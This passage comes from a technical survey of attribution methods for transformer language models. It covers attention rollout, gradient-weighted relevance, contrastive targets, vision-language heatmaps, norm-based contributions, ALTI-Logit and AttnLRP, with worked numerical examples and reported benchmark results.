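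Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models. One method multiplied attention weights by integrated gradients (gradients averaged along a path from a blank input to the real one). Another, perturbation, replaced each sentence in turn and measured how much the probability of the generated text dropped.

The table shows results on arithmetic word problems with added irrelevant sentences. Coverage is the fraction of relevant sentences whose score is within 50% of an equal share, and higher is better. The deletion test removes prompt sentences from the highest score down and measures the area under the curve of the output's probability, so lower is better. Each cell gives the result for row attribution, then for CAGE.

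| Test and scoring method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, attention × gradients | 0.518, 0.621 | 0.148, 0.153 | 0.353, 0.378 | 0.406, 0.399 |
| Coverage, perturbation | 0.237, 0.420 | 0.262, 0.437 | 0.191, 0.442 | 0.230, 0.425 |
| Deletion, attention × gradients | 0.268, 0.239 | 0.429, 0.409 | 0.315, 0.302 | 0.223, 0.218 |
| Deletion, perturbation | 0.289, 0.213 | 0.285, 0.221 | 0.238, 0.184 | 0.195, 0.154 |

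The 40% in the abstract's "average gains of up to 40%" in faithfulness is the average gain in coverage, on this dataset only. In the deletion tests, the average gains were 16% here and 11% on two other datasets, and CAGE beat row attribution in all 120 comparisons. The attention-based scores gained much less than perturbation did, so this evidence gives little reason to expect large improvements from adding CAGE to an attention method. Walker and Ewetz did not test plain attention or rollout.

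Setting negative scores to zero also makes a sentence that made the answer less likely look the same as an irrelevant one. Walker and Ewetz found that negative values, if kept, flipped sign along the paths and cancelled, and that some scores grew uncontrollably without the rescaling. In a smaller test on 100 questions, both constraints clearly improved the perturbation scores but made almost no difference for attention times gradients.

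Whether indirect influence should count depends on what we want to measure. If we delete "Ben has four apples" but leave "Together they have ten apples" in place, the model can still answer "five", so by this measure the deleted sentence has almost no effect. If we delete it and let the model write its reasoning again, the total will probably change and so will the answer. Reading the prompt columns alone suits the first test and CAGE suits the second, so a comparison between the two methods has to state whether the generated text was kept or written again.

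*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the idea to vision-language models, tracing contributions from images and text through the model's reasoning, again with a matrix of influences between pairs of tokens. *Tokengeist* (2026) extends it to multi-turn conversations by applying attribution recursively, with average attention as one of three scoring methods. By default, it follows the three strongest sources at each step, up to eight steps back.

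### Template markers and punctuation

Chat models use template tokens around the user's text to mark the start of the prompt and each speaker's turn. The last prompt position usually holds part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Its attention row is still the right one to read for the first response token, but in rollout, the share that the residual connection assigns to that position goes to a template token. Template tokens can also receive a large share of the attention in other rows, especially when one of them is the first token in the prompt.

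It is common to drop these columns before showing the scores. The remaining scores no longer sum to one, and we can either leave them as they are or divide them by 1 − a, where a is the share that was dropped. In a single row this changes the size of the scores but not their order. With several rows the order can change too, as in these two invented rows:

| | Template | key | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|
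| Row A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Row B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Mean, template dropped | – | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Mean, each row rescaled first | – | 0.525 | 0.475 |

Rescaling each row before averaging puts "key" ahead, because row A then counts as much as row B even though only a tenth of its attention was on the words. If most of row A's attention went to a marker because the words were of little relevance to the head, rescaling amplifies noise. Averaging first and rescaling afterwards keeps the original order, so it is the safer default. Either way, the dropped share should appear next to the scores, since a ranking based on 10% of the attention is less trustworthy than one based on 80%.

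Rescaling does correspond to something real inside the model. If a head could not see a token at all, the softmax would divide the other weights by exactly 1 − a. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses this to calculate what happens to a head's output o when it loses a token with weight a and value v:

o′ = (o − av) / (1 − a)

The change, o′ − o, equals a(o − v) / (1 − a). Dropping a token with a large weight therefore changes the head's output little if the token's value, v, is close to the original output, o. We can't determine from the weight alone whether dropping a marker is harmless.

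In rollout, it is better to drop columns after multiplying the layers, because dropping them earlier cuts every path through those positions, and some of those paths may carry information about real words. Wang and colleagues found that attention within a passage gathers on a few tokens such as full stops, and they suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the sentence. If so, the score of a full stop is partly evidence about the words before it.

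That is a reason not to delete punctuation automatically. Maiorca and colleagues found that removing it barely changed the agreement between models (from 0.867 to 0.871), so punctuation was not the source of that agreement. But their test measured only agreement, and AttnTrace did better when it concentrated on the most-attended tokens, including full stops. When scoring sentences or passages, punctuation can stay in, because its score counts toward the sentence it belongs to. In a ranking of single words, a full stop near the top means little by itself, and it is better to leave it out than to redistribute its score among the other words.

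## How the predicted token enters the score

Rollout's scores don't depend on which token the model predicts. To explain why the model chose "is" after "The key to the cabinets", a method also needs a target, which is a number computed from the model's output, such as the logit of "is".

### Weighting attention by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring in the target through gradients. They choose an output y and compute its gradient with respect to every attention weight, which is the rate at which y would change if that weight alone increased. They then multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

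Ā = mean over heads of (A ⊙ ∂y/∂A)⁺

Here ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative entries with zero. A relevance matrix R starts as the identity, because each position at first holds only its own token. Each layer, from the first to the last, then updates it:

R ← R + ĀR

The scores are the row of R at the readout position, where R = (I + Ā_L) × … × (I + Ā₁). This product has the same form as rollout's, but weights that don't contribute positively to y are set to zero, the identity has weight 1 instead of 1/2, and the rows no longer sum to one.

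The gradient also depends on the value vectors, which rollout ignores. A head's output at position i is the sum of Aᵢⱼvⱼ over all j, so the gradient for Aᵢⱼ is gᵢ · vⱼ, where gᵢ is the gradient of y with respect to that output. Multiplying this gradient by Aᵢⱼ gives a first-order estimate of how much the vector that the head moved from j to i contributed to y.

Chefer and colleagues worked with encoders for images and text and with an encoder-decoder object detector. In a decoder-only model, y becomes the logit of one generated token, and we read the row of the position that predicted it. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) uses this form as a baseline, but adds up the heads before removing negative values. If one head contributes 0.3 and another −0.3, the two cancel, whereas the original rule gives an average of 0.15.

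### One generated token, step by step

In this example, the prompt is shortened to three tokens, "key to cabinets", and the target is the logit of "is". The model has two layers with one head each, and the numbers are invented.

| Row | Attention to key, to, cabinets | Gradient | Positive part of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, key | 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.2, –, – | 0.2, 0, 0 |
| Layer 1, to | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 1.0, −0.5, – | 0.7, 0, 0 |
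| Layer 1, cabinets | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.5, −1.0 | 0.4, 0.1, 0 |
| Layer 2, cabinets | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 2.0, 1.0, −1.5 | 0.6, 0.5, 0 |

After layer 1, R is the identity plus the first three rows of products. The row for "key" is (1.2, 0, 0), the row for "to" is (0.7, 1, 0) and the row for "cabinets" is (0.4, 0.1, 1). Layer 2 then adds 0.6 times the "key" row and 0.5 times the "to" row to the "cabinets" row:

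- key: 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.47
- to: 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.60
- cabinets: 1.00

Rollout on the same attention weights gives 0.39, 0.22 and 0.39, with "cabinets" marginally ahead of "key". With the gradients, "key" ranks clearly first, which is a better result because the verb is singular.

A small part of that lead is an artefact of the gradient calculation, which treats the first token's attention to itself as free to vary even though it is always one. The resulting entry of 0.2 adds 0.12 to the score of "key".

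### Which rows can have a gradient

The table has only one row for layer 2 because the others are zero. The model computes the logit of "is" from the final state at "cabinets", and the last layer's attention at "key" or "to" can't affect that state. So in the last layer, only the row for "cabinets", the readout position, can have a non-zero gradient. In layer 1, every row up to and including the readout position can have a non-zero gradient, because layer 2 reads keys and values from all those positions. Rows after the readout position have zero gradients in every layer.

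This doesn't affect the readout row of R, since the last update to that row uses only the same row of Ā. The lower layers still contribute to the scores. For example, "key" gets 0.35 of its score from a path through "to". The other rows of R don't explain their own predictions, because they miss the last layer's update and their gradients measure effects on "is". A map for another token needs its own target and backward pass, the computation that produces the gradients.

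The readout position's own score behaves very differently from the rest. All the matrices are lower-triangular, so the diagonal of their product is the product of their diagonals:

R_PP = (1 + Ā_L,PP) × … × (1 + Ā₁,PP)

No factor is below one, so the score cannot fall below one at any model depth. In the example, attention from "cabinets" to itself works against "is" in both layers, yet "cabinets" scores 1.00, all of which comes from the identity matrix at the start.

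The other tokens have no such floor, so their rank relative to the readout token depends on the size of the gradients. If every gradient in the table were a tenth as large, "key" would score 0.105 and "to" 0.06, while the readout token, "cabinets", would still score 1.00. It would now rank first by a wide margin, even though the relative evidence had not changed. The ratio between "key" and "to" would also fall, from 2.5 to 1.7, because a path through attention in two layers multiplies two gradients and would shrink a hundredfold.

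Chefer and colleagues noticed that gradients make the attention part of R small. They separate the identity from R and rescale the rest so that each row sums to one in models where text and image attend to each other through separate layers. For a decoder, we can subtract the identity before ranking the tokens, which gives "cabinets" a score of zero here. That score doesn't measure the token's influence either, because the rule discards negative evidence and doesn't estimate what the residual connection contributes to the logit.

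### Logit, log-probability or a contrast

A logit can rise without the token becoming more likely, if the logits of its competitors rise as well. The log-probability takes the competitors into account. For a token y with logit z_y and probability p_y, its gradient is

∇log p_y = ∇z_y − Σᵥ pᵥ∇zᵥ

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This equals (1 − p_y) times the difference between the token's own gradient and the probability-weighted average gradient of all the other tokens. The factor 1 − p_y shrinks the gradient when the model is confident. With p_y at 0.9, and if attention does not affect the other logits, moving from the logit to the log-probability causes exactly the tenfold reduction above that put "cabinets" first.

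A third option is to compare the token with one chosen alternative. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". When they explain "barking" alone by multiplying each token's embedding by its gradient, the token just before the prediction, here "from", usually gets the highest score. That token matters because a verb that follows it ends in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" would also fit, so "from" doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" instead.

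The contrastive target is z_y − z_f, where f is the alternative, which Yin and Neubig call the foil. Log-probabilities give the same difference because the normalising term cancels. The evidence for "barking" comes out as "dog" when the foil is "crying" and as "stop" when the foil is "walking". The invented contributions below reproduce this pattern. The log-probability column assumes probabilities of 0.6 for "barking", 0.1 for "crying" and 0.3 for "walking".

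| Token | Logit of barking | Logit of crying | Logit of walking | Barking − crying | Barking − walking | Log-probability of barking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| dog | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| from | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attributing the logit shows which input tokens make "barking" a good continuation, and each contrast shows which ones favor it over a particular other word. The log-probability combines these contrasts, giving more weight to likelier competitors. "Stop" ranks first under the log-probability because "walking" is the main competitor.

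The score for "from" in the last column is zero, but deleting "from" could still sharply lower the log-probability of "barking". Words that don't fit after "from" have almost no probability in the full prompt, so they barely count in the gradient. Without "from", they become plausible again and could take probability away from "barking". A gradient and a removal test on the same log-probability can therefore disagree about the last token of the prompt.

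Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo with pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "themselves" and "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping". Simple rules identified the word that determines the correct form, here "teenagers". Across 12 sentence types, contrastive scores matched these words better overall than ordinary scores, which didn't always do better than random ones. The improvement was mostly larger when the determining word was further from the prediction. This suggests that attribution methods place some of the weight on the latest tokens because they score the predicted token alone, not against an alternative. The experiment used gradients and erasure, not attention, so the size of this effect for gradient-weighted relevance is unknown.

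Contrasts fit that method well, because reversing the difference recovers evidence that is lost when only the positive part is kept. With "is" minus "are" as the target, the rule keeps attention that favours the singular. Reversing the target to "are" minus "is" keeps attention that favours the plural instead, so "cabinets" can appear as evidence for the wrong verb.

Outside grammar tests, a suitable foil can be hard to find. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 926 failures by small models on four benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would steer the model back towards a correct answer if substituted there. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely. Only 17% of the failures on long agent tasks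 met these conditions, as did about 20% in coding and instruction following and 41% in mathematics. Even for these pairs, and with AttnLRP (a method that propagates relevance backwards through the whole network) instead of attention, they found the scores informative for only some failures.

### A whole response as the target

For a longer answer, we can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

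log P(response) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | prompt, earlier response tokens)

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum as its target and excludes punctuation and formatting markers from the scores. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the response fixed while masking parts of the prompt, and its target can be the full response or a chosen span. A span is useful for reasoning models, where the answer may be a few tokens at the end of a long text.

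A sum needs only one backward pass, but it weights the tokens unequally. Because of the factor 1 − p, a token with probability 0.99 contributes a seventieth as much as one with probability 0.3, other things being equal. The map therefore mostly explains the tokens to which the model gave lower probabilities. Some of these are part of the answer, but others may be arbitrary choices of wording.

Summing over response tokens also changes which attention weights contribute to gradient-weighted relevance. Suppose a weight in a lower layer has a product of 0.3 for one response token and −0.3 for another. In a single pass the two cancel, and the weight contributes nothing. If we instead compute a map for each token, with negative products set to zero, and then average the two maps, the weight contributes 0.15.

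*Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a still broader target, the sum of the highest logit at every position, including those inside the prompt. In the lower layers, the gradient of this sum mixes effects on the model's top predictions throughout the text, so the map isn't specific to the answer.

*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) computes attributions for the word that actually came next in a story, which may not be the word the model would have chosen. If that word spans several tokens, the paper uses the first as the target. For two of its models, the first token can be an artefact that decodes to an empty string, in which case the paper uses the second.

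### From words to images

Most recent adaptations of gradient-weighted relevance are for vision-language models, which convert an image into visual tokens that a decoder processes along with the text. The readout row's entries for the visual tokens form a heatmap over the image. Since the readout position normally holds a text token, its inflated self-score falls outside the heatmap.

Lei, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Related Token Compression in Multi-Modal Large Language Models from an Explainability Perspective*, follow Chefer's rule closely. They compute a separate R for each generated token, read its last row and average the visual scores over the response. To reduce computation, they discard the visual tokens with the lowest scores. They tested the method on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 13 image and video benchmarks. With half of the visual tokens left, the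 models kept over 98% of their performance on images and 99% on video. This shows that the discarded tokens weren't essential. However, good performance after pruning doesn't require an accurate ranking, because neighbouring parts of an image often repeat the same information.

These scores are available only after the model has answered, which is too late to save computation. Lei and colleagues therefore trained a small convolutional network to predict them from first-layer attention. When these predictions were used for pruning, two of the models kept over 97% of their performance after losing 75% of the video tokens. So first-layer attention contains much of the information needed for pruning.

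*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) also runs one backward pass per generated token, with the token's logit as the target, but replaces the plain averages with weighted ones. It gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive, and to layers that are deep or have large gradients. Response tokens get more weight if the model was confident in them and if they relate strongly to the prompt, whereas a summed log-probability gives more weight to uncertain tokens.

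As written, Shen's update adds the identity twice, giving R ← (2I + αE)R, where E is a layer's weighted attention and α is its share of the total layer weight. With 32 equally weighted layers, attention would make up 1/65 of each update instead of 1/33, so the map would depend even less on paths through several layers. GLIMPSE beat earlier methods by over 46% in rank correlation with records of where people looked when answering questions about images. This tests plausibility, since the model may use different parts of the image from the ones people look at.

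Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, call their version layer-wise propagation of visual attention (LPV). LPV multiplies attention by the positive part of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss (negative log-probability) of selected output tokens. It then averages over heads, adds the identity matrix and rescales each row to sum to one. Finally, it multiplies together the resulting matrices from only the last K layers.

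Leaving out the lower layers makes the product more stable, but its columns then refer to the states entering the first of the K included layers rather than to the original input. Those states already contain information from other positions. A single backward pass also computes the gradients for all the selected tokens together, so in the lower layers the gradients for one token's row include effects on later selected tokens. The map is specific to one token only if that token is the only target.

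The sign of the gradient is also a problem. The loss falls when the token becomes more likely, so a positive gradient means that increasing the attention would make the token less likely. In the earlier example, the published formula would keep the attention from "cabinets" to itself and drop the attention to "key". Sengupta and colleagues describe LPV as emphasising attention that is useful for the prediction, so either the formula lacks a minus sign or the maps show the reverse of what they intended.

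They used LPV to study how models count shapes in synthetic images, and did not test LPV itself by removing parts of the image. When the shapes had textures, more detailed prompts increased the overlap between the heatmap and the shapes. But the mean relative counting error of one model, Kimi-VL, rose from 0.076 with the simplest prompt to 0.174 with the most detailed. So a heatmap centred on the right objects did not show that the model had counted them correctly.

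### Words that hardly depend on the image

In the response "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", the model needs the image to predict "floral" but can largely predict "is" from the text. DEX-AR (Bousselham et al.) gives words like "is" less weight or none when it builds the map for the whole response.

For each generated token, DEX-AR computes a logit at every layer by applying the model's output matrix to that layer's state at the last position. It takes the gradient of this logit with respect to the same layer's attention. Only the last row of this gradient can be non-zero, for the same reason as in the final layer of a normal model. It then weights each head by how far its largest gradient on a visual token exceeds its largest gradient on a text token, with a minimum of zero. The generated token's heatmap is the weighted sum of the visual gradients over all heads and layers.

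DEX-AR weights the response tokens in a similar way:

δₜ = (largest visual gradient − largest text gradient)⁺

Each maximum covers all heads and layers. A token whose text gradient is larger than its visual gradient gets a weight of zero, so its heatmap does not affect the final map.

Bousselham and colleagues justify reading only the last row by calling the state at the last position the sole bottleneck for the next prediction. That is true at the top of the model, but in lower layers information from the image can also reach the last position through the words of the question. DEX-AR doesn't trace these paths because it adds the layers instead of multiplying them. It also uses gradients without multiplying them by attention, so a part of the image that received no attention can score highly if more attention to it would have raised the logit.

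To test the maps, the researchers covered up to 90% of the pixels in each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the model's perplexity on a fixed correct answer. Perplexity rises as the answer becomes less likely. The table shows the area under the curve of perplexity relative to the uncovered image. A larger area is better, and by the paper's formula, 0.9 means no change on average.

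| Model | Raw attention | Rollout | Chefer's rule | DEX-AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.17 | – | 2.06 | 2.31 |
| BakLLaVA | 11.47 | 6.13 | 11.15 | 18.10 |
| PaliGemma | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.71 | 2.71 |
| Florence-2 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

DEX-AR does best on all four models, but Chefer's rule beats raw attention only on Florence-2, where every method is below 0.9. Using the target through Chefer's rule therefore improved almost nothing in these tests. The rule also took 6.2 seconds per image, compared with 0.45 for raw attention and 0.71 for DEX-AR. On a second dataset, which consists of questions about images, most scores are so close to 0.9 that they hardly distinguish the methods.

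A separate test of the token weights used constructed answers such as "I see a dog as well as a chair", with the filler words marked. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of the explanation that fell in the correct regions was 45% without filtering, 63% with the head weights, 92.5% with the token weights and 95% with both. The token weights were good at finding filler words in these fixed sentences, but the test doesn't show whether the remaining heatmaps were faithful.

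Dropping text-driven words can also hide errors. Suppose an image shows a plate but no fork, and a model adds "and a fork" to its description because forks and plates often appear together in text. "Fork" would probably have a larger text gradient than visual gradient, so DEX-AR would give it a weight of zero. The final map would show good visual support for the rest of the sentence and no trace of the invented fork. Reporting each word's δ next to the map would show that "fork" was left out.

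## Replacing raw attention weights with measured or learned contributions

A head that places half of its attention on "The" and half on "key" may still take almost everything from "key". Its output is a sum of vectors, one per token, and the attention weight only scales each vector. In this invented head, the vectors have two dimensions:

| Token | Attention weight | Vector | Length | Weight × vector | Length |
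|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 |
| key | 0.5 | (6, 8) | 10 | (3, 4) | 5 |

The head's output is (3.3, 3.6). Removing the contribution from "The" would leave (3, 4), which is close to the full output, while removing the contribution from "key" would leave (0.3, −0.4). "Key" accounts for 91% of the summed lengths of the two contributions, but raw attention and rollout would count the two tokens equally.

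### Measuring the vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed using these lengths as scores. If a token's state is x, the head would write the following vector if it gave that token all its attention:

f(x) = (xW_V + b_V) W_O

W_V and b_V produce the value vector, and W_O is the head's output matrix. If the token's attention weight is α, its contribution is ‖αf(x)‖, which is α times the norm (length) of f(x).

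In BERT-base, vector lengths within a head had a standard deviation averaging 22% of their mean, so for most tokens the attention weight is a fair guide to their contribution, but in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The biggest corrections were to the special tokens CLS and SEP (a separator between passages) and to punctuation, which received large weights but had short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for SEP, −0.34 for CLS and −0.25 for commas and full stops, compared with −0.06 for all other tokens.

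Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's vector lowers the measured contribution of an attention sink. The softmax makes a head's weights add up to one even when no token is useful to it. If the head puts the spare attention on a token with a short vector, it adds almost nothing to its output. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.8 and a length of 0.5 contributes 0.4, while a word with a weight of 0.2 and a length of 6 contributes 1.2, so the sink's share drops from 80% to 25%.

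In a decoder, the sink is usually the first token, which every query can attend to, and the correction works only if that token's vector is also short. Kobayashi and colleagues measured sink vectors in BERT, not in a decoder. Maiorca and colleagues provide some indirect support. In a small decoder, their marginal attention scores matched the Jacobian more closely when the scores included the same kind of vector length.

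For a single head, the calculation adds very little computation to a forward pass because it needs only one length per token. It requires the model's weights and the states entering each layer, so it can't be run on a closed model. Combining heads takes more memory. Two heads may write opposite vectors, so we have to add the vectors before measuring the length of the sum, which requires a separate vector for each pair of positions.

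### Adding the rest of the layer

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection matter equally. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the balance instead. They split the output of the attention block exactly into what came from other positions and what came from the position itself, through attention or the residual connection. The mixing ratio is

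r = ‖from other positions‖ / (‖from other positions‖ + ‖from itself‖)

The table shows the average ratio for two encoders, depending on what the calculation includes.

| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Vector lengths only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and an equal residual share, as in rollout | 48.6% | 47.9% |
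| Vector lengths and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

So rollout overstates the mixing between positions in these models by a factor of 2.5 to 3. The mixing ratio ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across the tokens and layers of BERT-base, and it was higher in models with fewer layers. We therefore can't set λ to 0.19 everywhere, especially in a decoder, since these were all masked language models.

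Measured contributions can reduce the weight given to an attention sink at the first token but increase the weight given to the last token. If each of 12 layers took 19% from other positions, the path straight up the residual connections would carry 0.81¹², or 8%, of the readout position's total score. With λ at one half and no attention from the readout position to itself, that path would carry 0.5¹², or 0.02%.

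The feed-forward block works on each position separately, but it can still change how much each token contributes. The state it receives at a position is already a mixture of several tokens, and the block can amplify one part of the mixture more than another. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) extended the norm-based method to cover this.

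A neuron's output is hard to divide among tokens because the activation function is not linear. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron's input, and the function leaves positive inputs unchanged but turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output is 2, but applying the function to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Integrated gradients, starting from zero, give 3 and −1, which add up to the correct output of 2.

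The 2024 study by Kobayashi and colleagues included two small decoders, GPT-2 and OPT. They measured how much each component changed the map of contributions. They calculated the change as one minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after the component. In GPT-2, the average change was 0.15 for the feed-forward network and 0.38 for the layer normalisation before it. The residual connection and normalisation around the feed-forward network also partly cancelled its effect. So in GPT-2, a method that leaves out normalisation misses more than one that leaves out the feed-forward network.

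### Splitting the logit among the input tokens

A vector's length doesn't indicate its direction, so a long vector may have no effect on the logit of "is", or may lower it. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, a method designed for decoders that measures how much each vector adds to the logit of the chosen token instead of measuring its length.

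It relies on the fact that the final state at the readout position t is the sum of everything written there. Multiplying that sum by U_w, the column of the output matrix for token w, splits the logit into parts:

logit(w) = x⁰ₜ · U_w + Σₗ Σⱼ Tˡₜⱼ · U_w + Σₗ oˡₜ · U_w

Here x⁰ₜ is the embedding of the token at the readout position, Tˡₜⱼ is the vector that attention in layer l moves from position j to t (summed over all heads), and oˡₜ is the output of the feed-forward block. The formula leaves out bias terms, and the method treats the attention weights and the scale of each layer normalisation as constants.

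The steps are:

1. Run the model and save the states and attention weights.
2. For each layer l and position j, compute Tˡₜⱼ · U_w, the amount added to or subtracted from the logit.
3. For each layer, build a matrix of how much every position's state draws on the positions below, with rows that sum to one. Multiply these matrices as in rollout, which gives the share mˡ⁻¹ⱼₛ of input token s in the state at position j entering layer l.
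4. Divide each logit update among the input tokens by these shares, and add up the results over positions and layers:

score(s) = Σₗ Σⱼ mˡ⁻¹ⱼₛ (Tˡₜⱼ · U_w)

In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a layer adds 10 to the logit through one position and 4 through another. If an input token makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, its score from that layer is 5 + 1 = 6.

These token scores depend on the target and, unlike rollout's, can be negative. Subtracting the scores for "are" from those for "is" gives a contrastive explanation. The readout token's direct contribution, x⁰ₜ · U_w, is also measured and may be small or negative, whereas rollout always gives the residual connection a positive share. However, the feed-forward terms remain separate, so the token scores don't account for the whole logit.

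A translation test shows how much direction matters. It compared three ways of matching words in a six-layer encoder-decoder against matches that people had marked in 508 German–English sentence pairs. The error rate was 48.6% for attention weights, 41.4% for vector lengths, and 26.0% for logit updates.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the highest scores in decoders fell on the word that determines the grammar. For GPT-2 Small, the table gives that word's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the word always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. "Untraced" scores use only steps 1 and 2 and credit each update to the token at position j.

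| Prediction | Average distance to the deciding word | Untraced | ALTI-Logit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "children" after "these" | 1 | 0.737 | 0.646 | 0.459 |
| The same, with an adjective in between | 2.1 | 0.951 | 0.807 | 0.397 |
| "has" after "A report about the Impressionists" | 3.9 | 0.802 | 0.949 | 0.488 |
| The right one of two names mentioned earlier | 14.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.245 |

Tracing does worse at a distance of 1 because the deciding word is the readout token itself, and tracing assigns part of each update to earlier tokens. For the same reason, tracing does better in the third row, where a plural noun comes between the subject and the verb. So ALTI-Logit reduces the preference for late tokens, which helps only if the evidence comes earlier.

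ALTI-Logit doesn't reliably remove the preference for the first token. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, extended it to Llama 3 and printed heatmaps for five sentences. The method gave high scores to the subject of the verb but also to the marker that begins the text. Step 3 probably contributes to this. The first position can draw only on itself, so the method credits everything that position adds to the logit to the first token, whereas it divides what a later position adds among that position's token and earlier ones.

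ALTI-Logit takes about two forward passes per explanation. The second is a custom calculation with the model's weights, which has to match the architecture. Arras and colleagues had to adapt this calculation to Llama's attention and normalisation, and they left out BERT because the calculation would have needed a substantial redesign.

### Sending relevance through the softmax

All the methods above take the attention weights as given, so they measure what a head moved from "key" but not what made the head attend to "key". AttnLRP (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) measures both.

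It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the logit and redistributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, and is designed to keep the total constant. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added. If two inputs add 8 and −3 to give a neuron a value of 5, and the neuron's relevance is 10, the inputs receive 16 and −6. Activation functions pass relevance through unchanged, and normalisation is treated as linear, with its scale held constant.

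Earlier versions of LRP for transformers gave all the relevance of an attention weight times a value to the value. AttnLRP splits it equally between the two. The attention weight's half then goes back through the softmax to the score, and from there to the query and the key. For the softmax, the rule is to multiply each score by its gradient. If weight aᵢ has relevance Rᵢ, this gives its score sᵢ the relevance

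R(sᵢ) = sᵢ (Rᵢ − aᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

The bracket compares a token's share of the relevance with its share of the attention, so high attention alone is not enough to give a token positive relevance at this step. For a sink with 80% of the attention and 10% of a total relevance of 1, the bracket is −0.7, so a positive score would receive negative relevance.

The rule doesn't keep the total relevance constant. Arras and colleagues point out that a softmax has non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the relevance behaves like a bias that belongs to no token.

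AttnLRP can still give the last token a high score. In the readout row, every query comes from the state at the readout position, so that position receives relevance through the query, positive or negative, even from heads that attend entirely to other tokens.

To compare the methods, Arras and colleagues built a dataset of 29,000 natural sentences and explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms. They also corrected an error in the earlier agreement tests, which always labeled the first subject in a sentence, even if it belonged to another verb. The correction raised ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 Small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

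| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP, attention weights constant | AttnLRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.326 |

The order reverses between the two model families, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Part of the reason may be that ALTI-Logit gives the begin-of-text marker high scores, which can push the subject from first place to second. But ALTI-Logit put the subject in the top two for only 69% of the sentences on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 87% on GPT-2 Small, and the marker can't fully explain this drop because a single marker in first place would not push the subject out of the top two. A method's success on one decoder is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

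AttnLRP's heatmaps for the same five Llama sentences were sparser and more focused on the subject, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to study which parts of a prompt influence generated code. They excluded special and template tokens from the scores, and normalised the scores for each generated token before averaging so that every token of the code counted equally. They found that example code in the prompt and the instructions attached to it had the most influence.

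The method requires one forward and one backward pass per target, access to the weights, and enough memory for the gradients. Arras and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient software can do the calculation by blocking the gradient through half of each product. On Llama-3.2-1B, their version ran 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as the original AttnLRP library.

### Learning which heads to trust

AT2 (Attribution with Attention), the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, goes back to raw attention weights and learns how much each head's weights should count. It doesn't measure vectors or trace paths between layers. For a piece of text i, which may be a token or a sentence, the score is

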